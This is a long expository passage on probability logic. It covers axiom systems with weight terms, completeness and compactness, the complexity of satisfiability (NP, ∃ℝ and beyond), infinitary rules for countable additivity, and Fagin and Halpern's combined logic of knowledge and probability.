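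1. Propositional reasoning puts f into the form of a disjunction, where each disjunct is a conjunction of inequalities and negated inequalities. At least one disjunct is consistent, since otherwise the axioms would refute all of them and so refute f. It is enough to find a model for that disjunct.
2. Suppose f contains N atomic sentences. A state description is a conjunction that includes each of them or its negation, so there are 2ᴺ state descriptions. The axioms prove that the weight of any formula is the sum of the weights of the state descriptions that imply it. For example, w(p ∨ q) = w(p ∧ q) + w(p ∧ ¬q) + w(¬p ∧ q). Replace every weight term in the disjunct with such a sum.
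3. Add the provable facts that each state description has a weight of at least 0 and that all these weights add up to 1.
4. Put an unknown in place of the weight of each state description. The result is a system of linear inequalities.
5. If the system had no solution, its negation would be true for all real numbers and so would be an instance of Ineq. The axioms would then refute the disjunct, which is consistent. So there is a solution, and its values are the weights of the worlds in a model of f.

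Completeness proofs in modal logic usually cover all consistent formulas with a single model whose worlds are the maximal consistent sets. Halpern and Pucella explain that this approach fails here because the logic is not compact. The method of Fagin and colleagues builds a new model for each formula, so it gives weak but not strong completeness.

Ineq accepts every valid formula about linear inequalities as an axiom. A mechanical procedure can decide whether such a formula is valid, so one can always check whether a line of a proof is an axiom. Fagin and colleagues also gave explicit axioms that can replace Ineq, for readers who think it assumes too much.

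Ibeling and colleagues later found a simpler replacement. Their language compares sums of weight terms and has no numerical coefficients, so "p has probability at least 2/7" is written as "seven copies of w(p) add up to at least two copies of w(true)". Their axioms for sums state that order and grouping do not matter and that adding 0 changes nothing, and two more allow equal amounts to cancel. The completeness proof eliminates the unknowns one at a time, using a version of the Fourier–Motzkin method. For example, x + a > b and c > x + d together give a + c > b + d, which no longer contains x. When non-negativity is among the inequalities, eliminating an unknown does not change whether the system has a solution. After the last elimination, only comparisons of 0 with 0 remain. If the original system had no solution, one of these is false, and the axioms refute it.

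### A few worlds are always enough

The model in the completeness proof can be very large. With 30 atomic sentences, there are more than a billion state descriptions, but most of them can have weight 0 by a result from linear algebra.

Suppose f has a model and contains k different weight terms. Any distribution that gives these terms the same values as the model also makes f true. Such a distribution only has to satisfy k + 1 linear equations, one for each weight term and one for the total weight of 1. If more than k + 1 state descriptions have positive weight, there are more positive unknowns than equations, so some of these weights can change while every equation stays true. Because the total stays at 1, some weights fall as others rise, and the change can continue until the first weight reaches 0. Repeating this procedure brings the number of positive weights down to k + 1 or fewer.

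The 4/7 example has two weight terms and so three equations. One solution has the weights 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 1/7, all positive. Raising x₁ and lowering x₃ by the same amount keeps all three equations true. When x₃ reaches 0, the weights are 4/7, 2/7, 0 and 1/7, so three worlds are enough. A formula with 30 atomic sentences and five weight terms needs at most six worlds.

Because this small model exists, the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a formula has a model, is in the class NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than some power of the length of the input. The certificate here is a list of at most k + 1 worlds with their weights. If the coefficients of f are integers, the weights can always be fractions that are short in this sense. (Multiplying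 through removes any fractions from the coefficients, so w(φ) ≥ 2/3 becomes 3w(φ) ≥ 2.) A computer can check the certificate by evaluating each propositional formula at each listed world, adding up the weights and testing the inequalities.

The problem is also NP-hard, because a propositional formula φ is satisfiable exactly when w(φ) > 0 is. So satisfiability is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. According to *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017), Georgakopoulos and colleagues had already proved a similar result in the 1980s for PSAT, the probabilistic version of propositional satisfiability. They too reduced the problem to a linear system.

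### When some extensions have no probability

So far every extension has been measurable. When some are not, w(φ) denotes the inner measure of ⟦φ⟧, which is the measure of the largest measurable set inside it. Additivity then fails. For example, in the earlier model with a fair first coin and an unknown second one, q and ¬q both have inner measure 0, but their disjunction has inner measure 1.

Inner measures obey a weaker law. For two formulas it is

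w(φ ∨ ψ) ≥ w(φ) + w(ψ) − w(φ ∧ ψ).

For a probability measure the two sides are equal. A similar inequality for three formulas subtracts the weights of the pairwise conjunctions and adds back the weight of the triple one, and so on for any number of formulas. Halpern and Pucella note that replacing the equality in this inclusion–exclusion principle with an inequality leads to the characterisation of Dempster–Shafer belief functions. In the axiom system, these inequalities replace additivity, and w(false) = 0, which previously followed from additivity, is added as an axiom.

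A belief function distributes weight over sets of worlds instead of single worlds. The weight on a set represents evidence that the actual world is somewhere in the set, without indicating where. The degree of belief in φ is the total weight of the sets in which φ is true at every world. An inner measure works the same way, since the weight of a measurable set counts towards φ only if φ is true at every world in the set. Fagin and colleagues based their correspondence between belief functions and inner measures on this similarity.

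The 4/7 example shows what is lost without additivity. Suppose again that w(p ∨ q) = 6/7 and w(p → q) = 5/7. The conjunction of the premises is equivalent to q and their disjunction is a tautology, so the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 6/7 + 5/7 − w(q), and w(q) is at least 4/7. But q implies p → q, so w(q) is at most 5/7. The exact value has become a range, and the upper end is possible. Take these three measurable sets, and let no smaller non-empty set be measurable:

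| Measurable set | Weight | Where p ∨ q is true | Where p → q is true | Where q is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world with p and q true | 5/7 | throughout | throughout | throughout |
| One world with p true and q false | 1/7 | throughout | nowhere | nowhere |
| Two worlds with q false, p true at only one | 1/7 | at one world | at one world | nowhere |

Only sets marked "throughout" contribute to a formula's inner measure, which is 6/7 for p ∨ q and 5/7 for both p → q and q. The last row represents ignorance about p. Extending the measure to that row's two worlds separately would raise the probability of at least one of the premises, but not of q.

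The completeness proof needs more unknowns in this setting, because the weights of the state descriptions no longer determine the weights of other formulas. Halpern and Pucella faced the same problem in their logic of upper probabilities, where w(φ) is the least upper bound of the probabilities that the measures in a set assign to φ. Their linear systems have an unknown for each propositional formula, counting equivalent formulas once. Two atomic sentences therefore require 16 unknowns instead of 4, and three require 256 instead of 8. Satisfiability is still NP-complete, and they conjecture that a single theorem underlies the results on probability, inner measures, belief functions and upper probabilities.

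### Multiplying weights

Linear formulas can express some conditional probabilities. Ivanovska and Giese write "the probability of φ given ψ is at least c" as w(φ ∧ ψ) − c·w(ψ) ≥ 0. (This is true whenever ψ has probability 0, a case where the usual ratio has no value.) But a comparison between two conditional probabilities requires multiplication. "φ is at least as probable given ψ as χ is given δ" becomes

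w(φ ∧ ψ)·w(δ) ≥ w(χ ∧ δ)·w(ψ).

No linear formula can express independence either. Consider only models where p and q have the same probability x, and let y be the probability of p ∧ q. The four state descriptions then have the weights y, x − y, x − y and 1 − 2x + y, so any linear formula about p and q becomes a finite combination of linear conditions on x and y. The pairs (x, y) that satisfy such a combination form a set made up of finitely many points, line segments and regions with straight edges. The models in which p and q are independent are those on the curve y = x², which is not a set of this kind.

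Fagin and colleagues therefore considered a larger language whose basic formulas compare polynomials in weight terms. Ivanovska and Giese chose a smaller extension to describe Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that specify how the probability of each variable depends on the variables directly above it and which variables are independent given others. Four linear formulas express how A depends on B and C, one for each combination of truth values of B and C. To express independence, they added conditional independence statements as basic formulas, with three new rules. They proved that if every variable has two values, the system can derive any conditional probability that the network determines for conjunctions of its variables or their negations. When the network's probabilities are ranges instead of exact values, the system cannot always derive the best bounds.

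Ibeling and colleagues give a finite list of axiom schemes for the full polynomial language and prove it complete. Their proof uses a Positivstellensatz, a theorem of real algebraic geometry, because eliminating unknowns from linear inequalities no longer suffices. By this theorem, if a system of polynomial inequalities has no real solution, some algebraic identity proves that it has none.

### How products affect complexity

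The argument for small models still works when formulas multiply weight terms, because it keeps the value of every weight term the same. A satisfiable polynomial formula with k weight terms therefore has a model with at most k + 1 worlds of positive weight.

The certificate fails because it may be impossible to write down the weights. Products can force a probability to be irrational, as in the earlier example with 1/√2. Even rational weights can be too long to write out. Let p₀ have probability 1/2, and let each of p₁, p₂, …, p₃₀ have the square of the probability of the one before. A short formula can state these conditions, but the probability of p₃₀ is a fraction whose denominator has more than a billion binary digits.

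We can still guess the worlds and leave their weights as unknowns. We then have to decide whether some real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities. This problem is called the existential theory of the reals, and the complexity class ∃ℝ contains every problem that can be translated into it in polynomial time. The class also includes the problem of deciding whether a given graph can be drawn with straight lines in a specified way. Guessing the worlds first keeps our problem in ∃ℝ, because ten Cate and colleagues showed in 2013 that a problem belongs to ∃ℝ if guessing followed by a polynomial-time translation reduces it to one in ∃ℝ.

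Fagin and colleagues had shown only that satisfiability for the polynomial language is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, proved that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, as is satisfiability for a language that only compares conditional probabilities. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) gives the same result for the polynomial language. NP is contained in ∃ℝ, which is contained in PSPACE, but nobody knows whether either inclusion is strict. The polynomial language is therefore probably harder than the linear one, though nobody has proved it.

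Satisfiability can be ∃ℝ-complete even when a language allows very little multiplication. Ibeling and colleagues proved this for a language that can state only that two probabilities are equal or that two events are independent. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) shows that satisfiability for polynomial formulas remains ∃ℝ-complete if they concern a single variable with many possible values, or if every variable has two values and each weight term mentions only one variable. The difficulty in both cases comes from the arithmetic, since no weight term describes how different variables are related.

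Two further extensions go beyond ∃ℝ, as far as anyone knows. Speranski, in *Sharpening complexity results in quantified probability logic*, reports that Fagin and colleagues also allowed quantifiers over real numbers, as in "for every real number x". Satisfiability is then in EXPSPACE, the class of problems that need at most an exponential amount of memory. It is decidable because Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for the first-order theory of the real numbers. (Quantifiers over events or over objects generally make the logic undecidable.)

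The other extension adds the summation sign. Probability theorists often write a probability as a sum over all values of other variables, and *The Existential Theory of the Reals with Summation Operators* (2024) argues that an analysis of this standard notation has to represent such sums directly. A sum over 30 two-valued variables has more than a billion terms, so writing it out in the polynomial language can make a formula exponentially longer.

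| Basic formulas | Satisfiability problem |
|---|---|
| Linear inequalities | NP-complete |
| Comparisons of conditional probabilities | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Polynomial inequalities | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Polynomial inequalities with summation signs | succ∃ℝ-complete |
| Polynomial inequalities with quantifiers over real numbers | in EXPSPACE |

The class succ∃ℝ is the counterpart of ∃ℝ for systems of polynomials that have a short description but may be exponentially long when written out. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023), which proved the result for summation signs, notes that succ∃ℝ contains every problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time. That class is strictly larger than NP, so reasoning with summation signs is provably harder than reasoning with linear inequalities.

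## Why do finite proofs miss some consequences?

The axiom systems for weight terms prove every valid formula, but some conclusions need infinitely many premises, and a finite proof can use only finitely many. For example, if p has probability at most 1/n for every positive whole number n, then p has probability 0, because no positive real number is less than or equal to every 1/n (the Archimedean property of the real numbers). In operator notation, the premises M_1 p, M_(1/2) p, M_(1/3) p, … together imply M_0 p.

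A finite proof uses only finitely many of these premises. If the strictest one it uses is M_(1/1000) p, then a model in which p has probability 1/1000 makes all the premises used true and the conclusion false, so a sound system cannot contain the proof. No sound system with finite proofs is therefore strongly complete. Adding axioms doesn't change this, and neither does allowing sums of weight terms, since the language with sums can state the same premises.

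The example also shows that the logic is not compact. If we add the formula ¬M_0 p, "p has positive probability", to the premises, the enlarged set has no model. Yet any finite part of it has a model, which we get by giving p probability 1/n for the largest n in that part.

No other kind of proof that a machine could check would capture all the consequences either. Suppose we take a computer program and include M_(1/n) p as a premise whenever the program is still running after n steps. If the program runs forever, all the premises are present and M_0 p follows. If it stops, only finitely many are present and M_0 p does not follow. So a machine that could list the consequences of every such set of premises could also list all the programs that run forever, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no machine can do that.

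### A maximal consistent set that describes no world

The lack of compactness rules out the usual single model, whose worlds are all the maximal consistent sets. A consistent set is maximal if adding any other formula would make it inconsistent. In this model, a formula should be true at a world exactly when it belongs to that world. Each world Γ therefore needs a measure that gives the set of worlds containing φ a probability of at least r exactly when L_r φ belongs to Γ.

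The set that contains ¬M_0 p and every M_(1/n) p is consistent in any sound system with finite proofs, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its formulas, and every finite subset has a model. So some maximal consistent set Γ includes it. The measure at Γ would have to give p a positive probability that is at most 1/n for every n. No real number meets this condition, so Γ cannot be a world.

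### What Aumann's axioms leave out

Weak completeness is still possible, even for the simple language of L_r operators with world-dependent measures. The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed axioms for this language in his 1995 lecture notes. He left them out of the version he published in 1999, where he reported that he had not found a deductive system for the language. In *Probability Logic for Type Spaces* (2001), Heifetz and Mongin proved that the 1995 axioms are incomplete and gave a weakly complete system.

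The axioms do cover some cases of additivity. They prove, for instance, that if φ ∧ ψ has probability less than a and φ ∧ ¬ψ has probability less than b, then φ has probability less than a + b. But they do not prove the same statement with "at most" in all three places, or the mixed version:

M_a(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ ¬L_b(φ ∧ ¬ψ) → ¬L_(a+b) φ.

To show this, Heifetz and Mongin built a deviant model with an infinitesimal ε, a positive quantity smaller than every positive rational number.

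| World | Weight | φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 + ε | true | true |
| 2 | 1/3 − ε | true | false |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε | false | false |

The weights add up to 1 + ε, but the axioms mention only rational thresholds, and they all remain true in models like this one. The mixed principle fails for a = b = 1/3. Its premise M_(1/3)(φ ∧ ψ) means that ¬(φ ∧ ψ) has probability at least 2/3, which holds because worlds 2 and 3 together weigh exactly 2/3. Its other premise holds because φ ∧ ¬ψ is true only at world 2, whose weight is below 1/3. The conclusion is false because it requires φ to have weight less than 2/3, and φ has weight exactly 2/3. The axioms therefore cannot prove the principle.

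### The rule about two lists

Heifetz and Mongin's system has the following axioms and rules, where "true" stands for any tautology.

| Axiom or rule | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| Any complete system for propositional logic | Ordinary reasoning with ¬, ∧, ∨ and → |
| L_0 φ | No probability is negative |
| L_r true | A tautology has probability 1 |
| L_r φ → ¬L_s ¬φ, if r + s > 1 | φ and ¬φ cannot have a total above 1 |
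| ¬L_r φ → M_r φ | A probability below r is at most r |
| If φ and ψ are provably equivalent, infer L_r φ ↔ L_r ψ | Equivalent formulas have the same probability |
| The rule about two lists | Additivity, in every form the language can express |

The last rule concerns two lists of formulas, φ₁, …, φₘ and ψ₁, …, ψₙ. Suppose the system proves that equally many formulas in each list are true. That is, it proves that at least one φ is true if and only if at least one ψ is, that at least two φs are true if and only if at least two ψs are, and so on. We may then infer

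L_(a₁) φ₁ ∧ … ∧ L_(aₘ) φₘ ∧ M_(b₂) ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ M_(bₙ) ψₙ → L_c ψ₁,

where c = (a₁ + … + aₘ) − (b₂ + … + bₙ), provided that c lies between 0 and 1.

The rule is sound because the probabilities of the formulas in a list add up to the expected number of true formulas in it. If the two lists have equally many true formulas at every world, their probabilities have the same sum. This sum is at least a₁ + … + aₘ, because of the bounds on the first list. In the second list, ψ₂, …, ψₙ contribute at most b₂ + … + bₙ, so the probability of ψ₁ is at least (a₁ + … + aₘ) − (b₂ + … + bₙ).

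The earlier example, in which p ∨ q has probability 6/7 and p → q has probability 5/7, is a small instance. The first list contains p ∨ q and p → q, and the second contains q and "true".

| World | True formulas in the first list | True formulas in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | both (2) | both (2) |
| p true, q false | p ∨ q (1) | "true" (1) |
| p false, q true | both (2) | both (2) |
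| p false, q false | p → q (1) | "true" (1) |

The numbers match in every row, so the rule gives

L_(6/7)(p ∨ q) ∧ L_(5/7)(p → q) ∧ M_1 true → L_(4/7) q.

M_1 true always holds, so q has probability at least 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 4/7. For the upper bound, the first list is ¬(p ∨ q) and ¬(p → q), and the second contains only ¬q. If q is false, exactly one formula in the first list is true, and if q is true, neither is. The two formulas have probabilities of at least 1/7 and 2/7, so ¬q has probability at least 3/7 and q has probability at most 4/7.

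The rule also yields the mixed principle, which Aumann's axioms lack, when one list contains only φ and the other contains φ ∧ ψ and φ ∧ ¬ψ. Heifetz and Mongin left open whether adding just the "at most" version of additivity would make Aumann's axioms complete. Their rule is cumbersome, but it serves the same purpose as sums of weight terms in the language of Fagin and colleagues.

### Completeness for one formula at a time

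Like Fagin and colleagues, Heifetz and Mongin prove weak completeness by building a separate finite model for each consistent formula. They restrict the language to the formula's atomic sentences, its nesting depth, and thresholds that are multiples of 1/d, where d is the lowest common denominator of the formula's thresholds. If the formula mentions 1/2 and 1/3, for example, the restricted language has only the thresholds 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The restricted language has finitely many formulas up to logical equivalence, so it has finitely many maximal consistent sets, which are the worlds of the model.

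Each of these sets either fixes the probability of a formula at a multiple of 1/6 or places it strictly between two neighbouring multiples. The problem with M_(1/n) p cannot arise, because the set can at most require p to have a positive probability below 1/6, and many values satisfy that. The proof must still show that one measure meets all these conditions at once. By a theorem of convex analysis due to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, if there were no such measure, there would be two lists of formulas with the same number true at every world but with incompatible bounds on the sums of their probabilities. The set would then be inconsistent by the rule about two lists, so such a measure exists.

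In *The Modal Logic of Probability*, an earlier summary of this work, Heifetz and Mongin point out that the construction also makes the logic decidable, and that if 0 and 1 are the only thresholds, the system reduces to KD, the modal logic in which every world has at least one accessible world. The 2001 paper extends the result to Harsanyi type spaces, where agents are certain of their own probabilities, with the axioms L_r φ → L_1 L_r φ and ¬L_r φ → L_1 ¬L_r φ.

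### A rule with infinitely many premises

A more direct approach is to write the Archimedean property into a rule. Zhou (2007), in *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces*, keeps Aumann's axioms and replaces the rule about two lists with this one:

from γ → L_s φ for every s below r, infer γ → L_r φ.

Zhou proved that the resulting system is weakly complete and equivalent to Heifetz and Mongin's. The rule needs infinitely many premises, but one premise is enough for proving valid formulas. Lawrence Moss conjectured and Zhou proved that, given γ, φ and r, we can calculate a positive ε such that if γ → L_(r−ε) φ is provable, so is γ → L_r φ. In the simplest case, γ is L_s p, φ is p, and r and s are multiples of 1/10. We can then take ε = 1/20. If L_s p → L_(r−1/20) p is valid, s is at least r − 1/20, and for multiples of 1/10 this means that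 s is at least r. In general, ε is far smaller. Zhou's value shrinks exponentially as the number of maximal consistent sets in the restricted language grows.

If we let the infinite rule apply to premises as well as theorems, it derives M_0 p from the infinite set of all formulas M_(1/n) p, so the original counterexample disappears. But Zhou proved that a set of formulas can be closed under this rule and have a model for each of its finite subsets, yet still have no model itself.

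A simple version of the counterexample uses the set Γ from above, which describes no world. Imagine an agent who is certain of every formula in Γ and therefore gives every other formula probability 0. Any finite part of this description has a model. Some world in some model makes the relevant formulas of Γ true, and we can add a new world whose measure gives that world probability 1. The infinite rule derives nothing new, because each formula already has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Yet the whole description has no model. By countable additivity, the agent would have to give probability 1 to the set of worlds where all of Γ is true, and that set is empty. (Zhou's own construction uses probability 1/4 instead of certainty.)

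### Rules that secure countable additivity

The infinite rule therefore takes care of one number at a time but does not guarantee countable additivity. In 2010, Robert Goldblatt included an explicit rule for countable additivity in his deduction systems for a wide class of models on measurable spaces. Dexter Kozen and colleagues found that it is enough to let the Archimedean rule work inside other operators. Chopoghloo and Pourmahdian (2024), in *Dynamic Probability Logics*, state their rule as follows:

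from ψ → L_(r₁)…L_(rₖ) L_s φ for every s below r, infer ψ → L_(r₁)…L_(rₖ) L_r φ.

This rule lets us derive a contradiction from the assumption that the agent is certain of Γ. For every n, the agent is certain that p has probability at most 1/n, so L_1 L_(1−1/n) ¬p holds. The rule then gives L_1 L_1 ¬p, so the agent is certain that p has probability 0. But the agent is also certain that p has positive probability, and no one can be certain of both.

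Chopoghloo and Pourmahdian extend the rule to a logic of systems that change. Each model has a function f that takes every world w to a next world f(w), and the formula ○φ is true at w when φ is true at f(w). The formula ○L_0.7 rain means that rain has probability at least 0.7 at the next world, while L_0.7 ○rain means that the measure at the present world gives probability at least 0.7 to the set of worlds whose next world has rain. The two orders of the operators are equivalent for every formula and threshold in models where f preserves the measures in a suitable sense, and the axiom L_r ○φ ↔ ○L_r φ expresses this.

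The general system has axioms for finite additivity and monotonicity, two axioms that let ○ pass through ¬ and ∧, and a version of the nested rule in which any number of ○ signs may come first. Chopoghloo and Pourmahdian proved it strongly complete. They return to the model built from maximal consistent sets but construct those sets more carefully. They go through all the formulas in turn, adding each one or its negation. Whenever L_r φ does not follow from what is already in the set, they add ¬L_r φ and also ¬L_s φ for some s below r. Such an s exists because otherwise the infinite rule would have yielded L_r φ. As a result, if the finished set contains L_s φ for every s below r, it also contains L_r φ. They take the same precaution with nested formulas, which makes the measures countably additive.

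If f maps every world to itself, the result is strong completeness for ordinary probability logic. This is compatible with the failure of compactness because "consistent" now means that no proof, finite or infinite, leads to a contradiction. However, nobody can write out an infinite proof in full or check it line by line. The argument about programs that run forever shows that every strongly complete system for this language has some limitation of this kind.

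### Infinite conjunctions

We can also put the infinity into the formulas. If the language allows countably infinite conjunctions, the troublesome inference becomes one valid formula,

(M_1 p ∧ M_(1/2) p ∧ M_(1/3) p ∧ …) → M_0 p,

and an axiom can state it. Countable additivity is just as easy to express. In 2012, Martin Meier proved strong completeness for an infinitary language of this general kind, with Harsanyi type spaces as models, and Stefano Baratella later simplified the proof for a related class of models.

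This solution has more drawbacks than the last one. Formulas as well as proofs can be infinitely long, and there are uncountably many formulas because every infinite set of atomic sentences has its own conjunction, so a construction that goes through the formulas one by one can't reach them all. Chopoghloo and Pourmahdian accordingly prove that their infinitary system is weakly complete for the full language and strongly complete for each countable fragment. However, the infinitary language can describe long-run behaviour. With an initial distribution added, it can define the probability of moving from one set of worlds to another in n steps, and hence properties such as whether a random process keeps returning to a given set.

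### Fewer thresholds or fewer values

Since the first counterexample uses infinitely many thresholds, it is tempting to allow only a finite number of them. Zhou proved that this does not restore compactness. The thresholds 1/2 and 1 are enough for a counterexample. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … say that successive coin tosses land heads, and consider these formulas:

- E_(1/2)(qᵢ ↔ qⱼ), for every two different tosses i and j
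- L_1(p → qᵢ), for every i
- ¬L_1 ¬p, which means that p has positive probability

Any finite part has a model with finitely many fair, independent tosses, where p is true exactly when all of them land heads. The whole set has no model. If each toss scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the square of the total score after n tosses is the sum of n terms equal to 1 and the products of the scores for pairs of different tosses. Each product is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the expected square is n. But in the worlds where p is true, except for some with total probability 0, every toss lands heads and the square is n². So the probability of p is at most n/n² = 1/n, for every n.

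A limit on the values that probabilities can take does work. Wiebe van der Hoek proposed such a logic in 1997, and de Carvalho Ferreira, Fisher and van der Hoek (2007), in *Specifying and Reasoning about Uncertain Agents*, developed it further. They fix a finite set of values that contains 0 and 1, contains 1 − x whenever it contains x, and contains the sum of any two members if that sum is at most 1. Every such set consists of equally spaced values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The characteristic axiom says that a probability greater than one allowed value is at least the next:

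¬M_0.3 φ → L_0.4 φ.

When probabilities are restricted to multiples of 0.1, the first counterexample fails at a finite stage. Any positive probability for p is at least 0.1, so M_(1/11) p alone implies that p has probability 0. Countable additivity also causes no problem, because at most ten worlds can have positive weight. Formulas may still mention other thresholds, but L_0.35 φ means the same as L_0.4 φ. The language can also express that φ has a probability, using the finite formula E_0 φ ∨ E_0.1 φ ∨ … ∨ E_1 φ. Heifetz and Mongin's language has no finite formula for this.

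A finite scale limits the probabilities that the models can represent. Two independent tosses of a fair coin both land heads with probability 0.25, which is missing from a scale in tenths. A finer scale can include 0.25, but every finite scale lacks the probability of some outcome of a longer series of tosses. The planning example of de Carvalho Ferreira and colleagues comes close to the same difficulty. A robot must dunk two packages in a toilet to be sure of defusing a bomb, each dunk has a 0.1 chance of clogging the toilet, and the specification gives the toilet a 0.8 chance of staying clear. If the two risks were independent, that chance would be 0.81, which requires a scale in hundredths. A finite scale seems best suited to rough degrees of confidence, and the paper mentions a verbal scale of nine steps from "impossible" to "certain". With 0 and 1 as the only values, the system becomes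 an ordinary modal logic of belief.

Van der Hoek's original logic let the measure vary from world to world. The 2007 version uses a fixed measure, which makes nested operators redundant. It also has an implemented procedure that turns a formula into numerical constraints and searches for allowed values that satisfy them.

### Exact probabilities with gaps

Schröder and Pattinson keep infinitely many values but drop "at least" and "at most". Their formula E_r φ says that φ has a probability and that this probability is exactly r. All values are rational, and some formulas may have no probability. These are the axioms:

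| Axiom | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| E_r φ → ¬E_s φ, for r ≠ s | A formula has at most one probability |
| E_r(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ E_s(φ ∧ ¬ψ) → E_(r+s) φ | Probabilities of non-overlapping parts add up |
| E_1 true | A tautology has probability 1 |
| E_r φ ∧ E_s(φ ∧ ψ) → E_(r−s)(φ ∧ ¬ψ) | If a whole and one part have probabilities, so does the rest |

Propositional logic and the rule for equivalent formulas complete the system. All its proofs are finite, and it is strongly complete.

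The premises M_(1/n) p have no direct counterpart in this language, but that alone would not make the logic compact. The set containing ¬E_r p for every rational r from 0 to 1 would be a counterexample if every formula had to have a rational probability. Each finite subset has a model in which p has a rational probability that the subset does not rule out, but the whole set would have no model. Schröder and Pattinson allow p to have no probability, in which case every formula in the set is true.

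Allowing irrational values instead would solve the problem for that set but not for others. Suppose that qₙ has probability exactly 1/2ⁿ for every n, that each p → qₙ has probability 1, and that E_0 p is false. If p has a probability, rational or not, it is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n and so must be 0, which contradicts the last condition. There is no contradiction if p has no probability. More generally, when infinitely many conditions would force a probability to equal a value that is ruled out, the model can leave that probability undefined.

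The sets of worlds that have probabilities need not form a σ-algebra. They include the set of all worlds and are closed under differences, when one set contains the other, and under unions of non-overlapping sets. They need not be closed under intersection, since the exact probabilities of φ and ψ do not determine that of φ ∧ ψ. The measure must be finitely additive but no longer has to be countably additive. The language can still express that a die lands on six with probability 1/6, but not that the probability is at least 1/6. The formula ¬E_0 φ no longer means that φ has positive probability, because it is also true when φ has no defined probability.

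## How do knowledge and probability fit together?

A person who has no probability for a hidden bit can still know that it is 0 or 1 and that someone else has seen it. A logic that covers both kinds of uncertainty needs a knowledge operator as well as weight terms. *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (Fagin and Halpern, 1994) presents such a logic for any finite number of agents.

Their models have a set of states (possible worlds) and a valuation. For each agent i, a model also has two components:

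- A knowledge relation divides the states into cells, and agent i cannot tell the states within a cell apart. R_i(s) is the cell that contains the state s.
- Each state s has a probability space for agent i. It consists of a set of states S_(i,s), a σ-algebra on that set and a measure μ_(i,s).

The formula K_i φ means "agent i knows φ", and w_i(φ) is the weight term for agent i. The truth clauses are:

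- K_i φ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every state in R_i(s).
- a₁w_i(φ₁) + … + aₖw_i(φₖ) ≥ b is true at s if and only if the inequality holds when each w_i(φ) stands for the measure μ_(i,s) of the states in S_(i,s) where φ is true.

If that set of states is not measurable, w_i(φ) stands for its inner measure. The formulas inside K_i and w_i can themselves contain K and w, so the language can express "agent 1 knows that agent 2 gives rain a probability of at least 0.7" as K_1(w_2(rain) ≥ 0.7).

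Because the relation divides the states into cells, K_i obeys the modal logic S5. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true, and agents know what they know and what they do not know. In *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*, a summary of Fagin and Halpern's work, Perry explains that they chose such a relation with distributed computing in mind. There, a cell contains the network states that a processor cannot distinguish because its own data are the same in each. The results carry over to other relations with small changes.

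### An unknown bit and a coin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the logic with a computer that selects a bit in some unknown way. If the bit is 0, someone tosses a fair coin. If it is 1, they toss a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. The agent sees neither the bit nor the toss, so all four states, 0H, 0T, 1H and 1T, are in one cell.

One model has two probability spaces. The space at 0H and 0T contains only those two states, with weight 1/2 each. The space at 1H and 1T contains only those two, with weights 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. Another model has a single space of all four states, which requires a prior probability for the bit. If the bit is 1 with probability x, the probability of heads is (1 − x)/2 + 2x/3, or 1/2 + x/6, which is 7/12 when x is 1/2. In the table, h means "the coin landed heads".

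| Formula | Two spaces | One space, x = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| w(h) = 1/2 | true at 0H and 0T | false everywhere |
| w(h) = 2/3 | true at 1H and 1T | false everywhere |
| K(w(h) = 1/2 ∨ w(h) = 2/3) | true everywhere | false everywhere |
| K(w(h) ≥ 1/2) | true everywhere | true everywhere |
| K(w(h) = 7/12) | false everywhere | true everywhere |

With two spaces, the agent knows that the probability of heads is 1/2 or 2/3 but not which, whereas with one space the agent knows that it is exactly 7/12. The extra precision comes entirely from the prior, and nothing in the story supports one value of x over another.

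If we keep a single space without choosing a prior, heads can't be measurable, because any probability for heads would determine x. If only the whole space and the empty set are measurable, the inner measure of heads is 0, and the model loses the information that heads has a probability of at least 1/2.

Fagin and Halpern's own example shows the same loss with a coin that is fair whatever the bit is. An agent performs an action if the coin lands heads and the bit is 1, or if it lands tails and the bit is 0. A single space can give heads probability 1/2 without giving the bit any probability, but then the set where the action takes place, {1H, 0T}, is not measurable and has inner measure 0. With a separate space for each bit, the action has probability 1/2 in both, so an observer who doesn't know the bit still knows that the probability is 1/2. This is surely right, since a fair coin leads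 to the action half the time whichever value the bit has.

### Conditions on the models

So far, nothing connects an agent's probabilities with what the agent knows. Fagin and Halpern considered five conditions that a model may satisfy, each with a corresponding axiom. In the table, χ stands for any inequality in agent i's weight terms, or the negation of one.

| Condition | What it requires | Axiom |
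|---|---|---|
| Consistency | S_(i,s) lies inside R_i(s) | K_i φ → w_i(φ) = 1 |
| Objectivity | At each state, all agents have the same space | An inequality in w_i implies the same inequality in w_j |
| Uniformity | Agent i has the same space at every state in S_(i,s) as at s | χ → w_i(χ) = 1 |
| State-determined probability | Agent i has the same space at every state in R_i(s) | χ → K_i χ |
| Measurability | Every formula defines a measurable subset of S_(i,s) | w_i(φ ∧ ψ) + w_i(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = w_i(φ) |

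Consistency prevents agents from giving positive probability to something they know to be false, so it is hard to give up if w_i is a degree of belief. It is less compelling if w_i is a chance, because someone who has just watched a fair coin land heads may still want to say that the chance of heads was 1/2.

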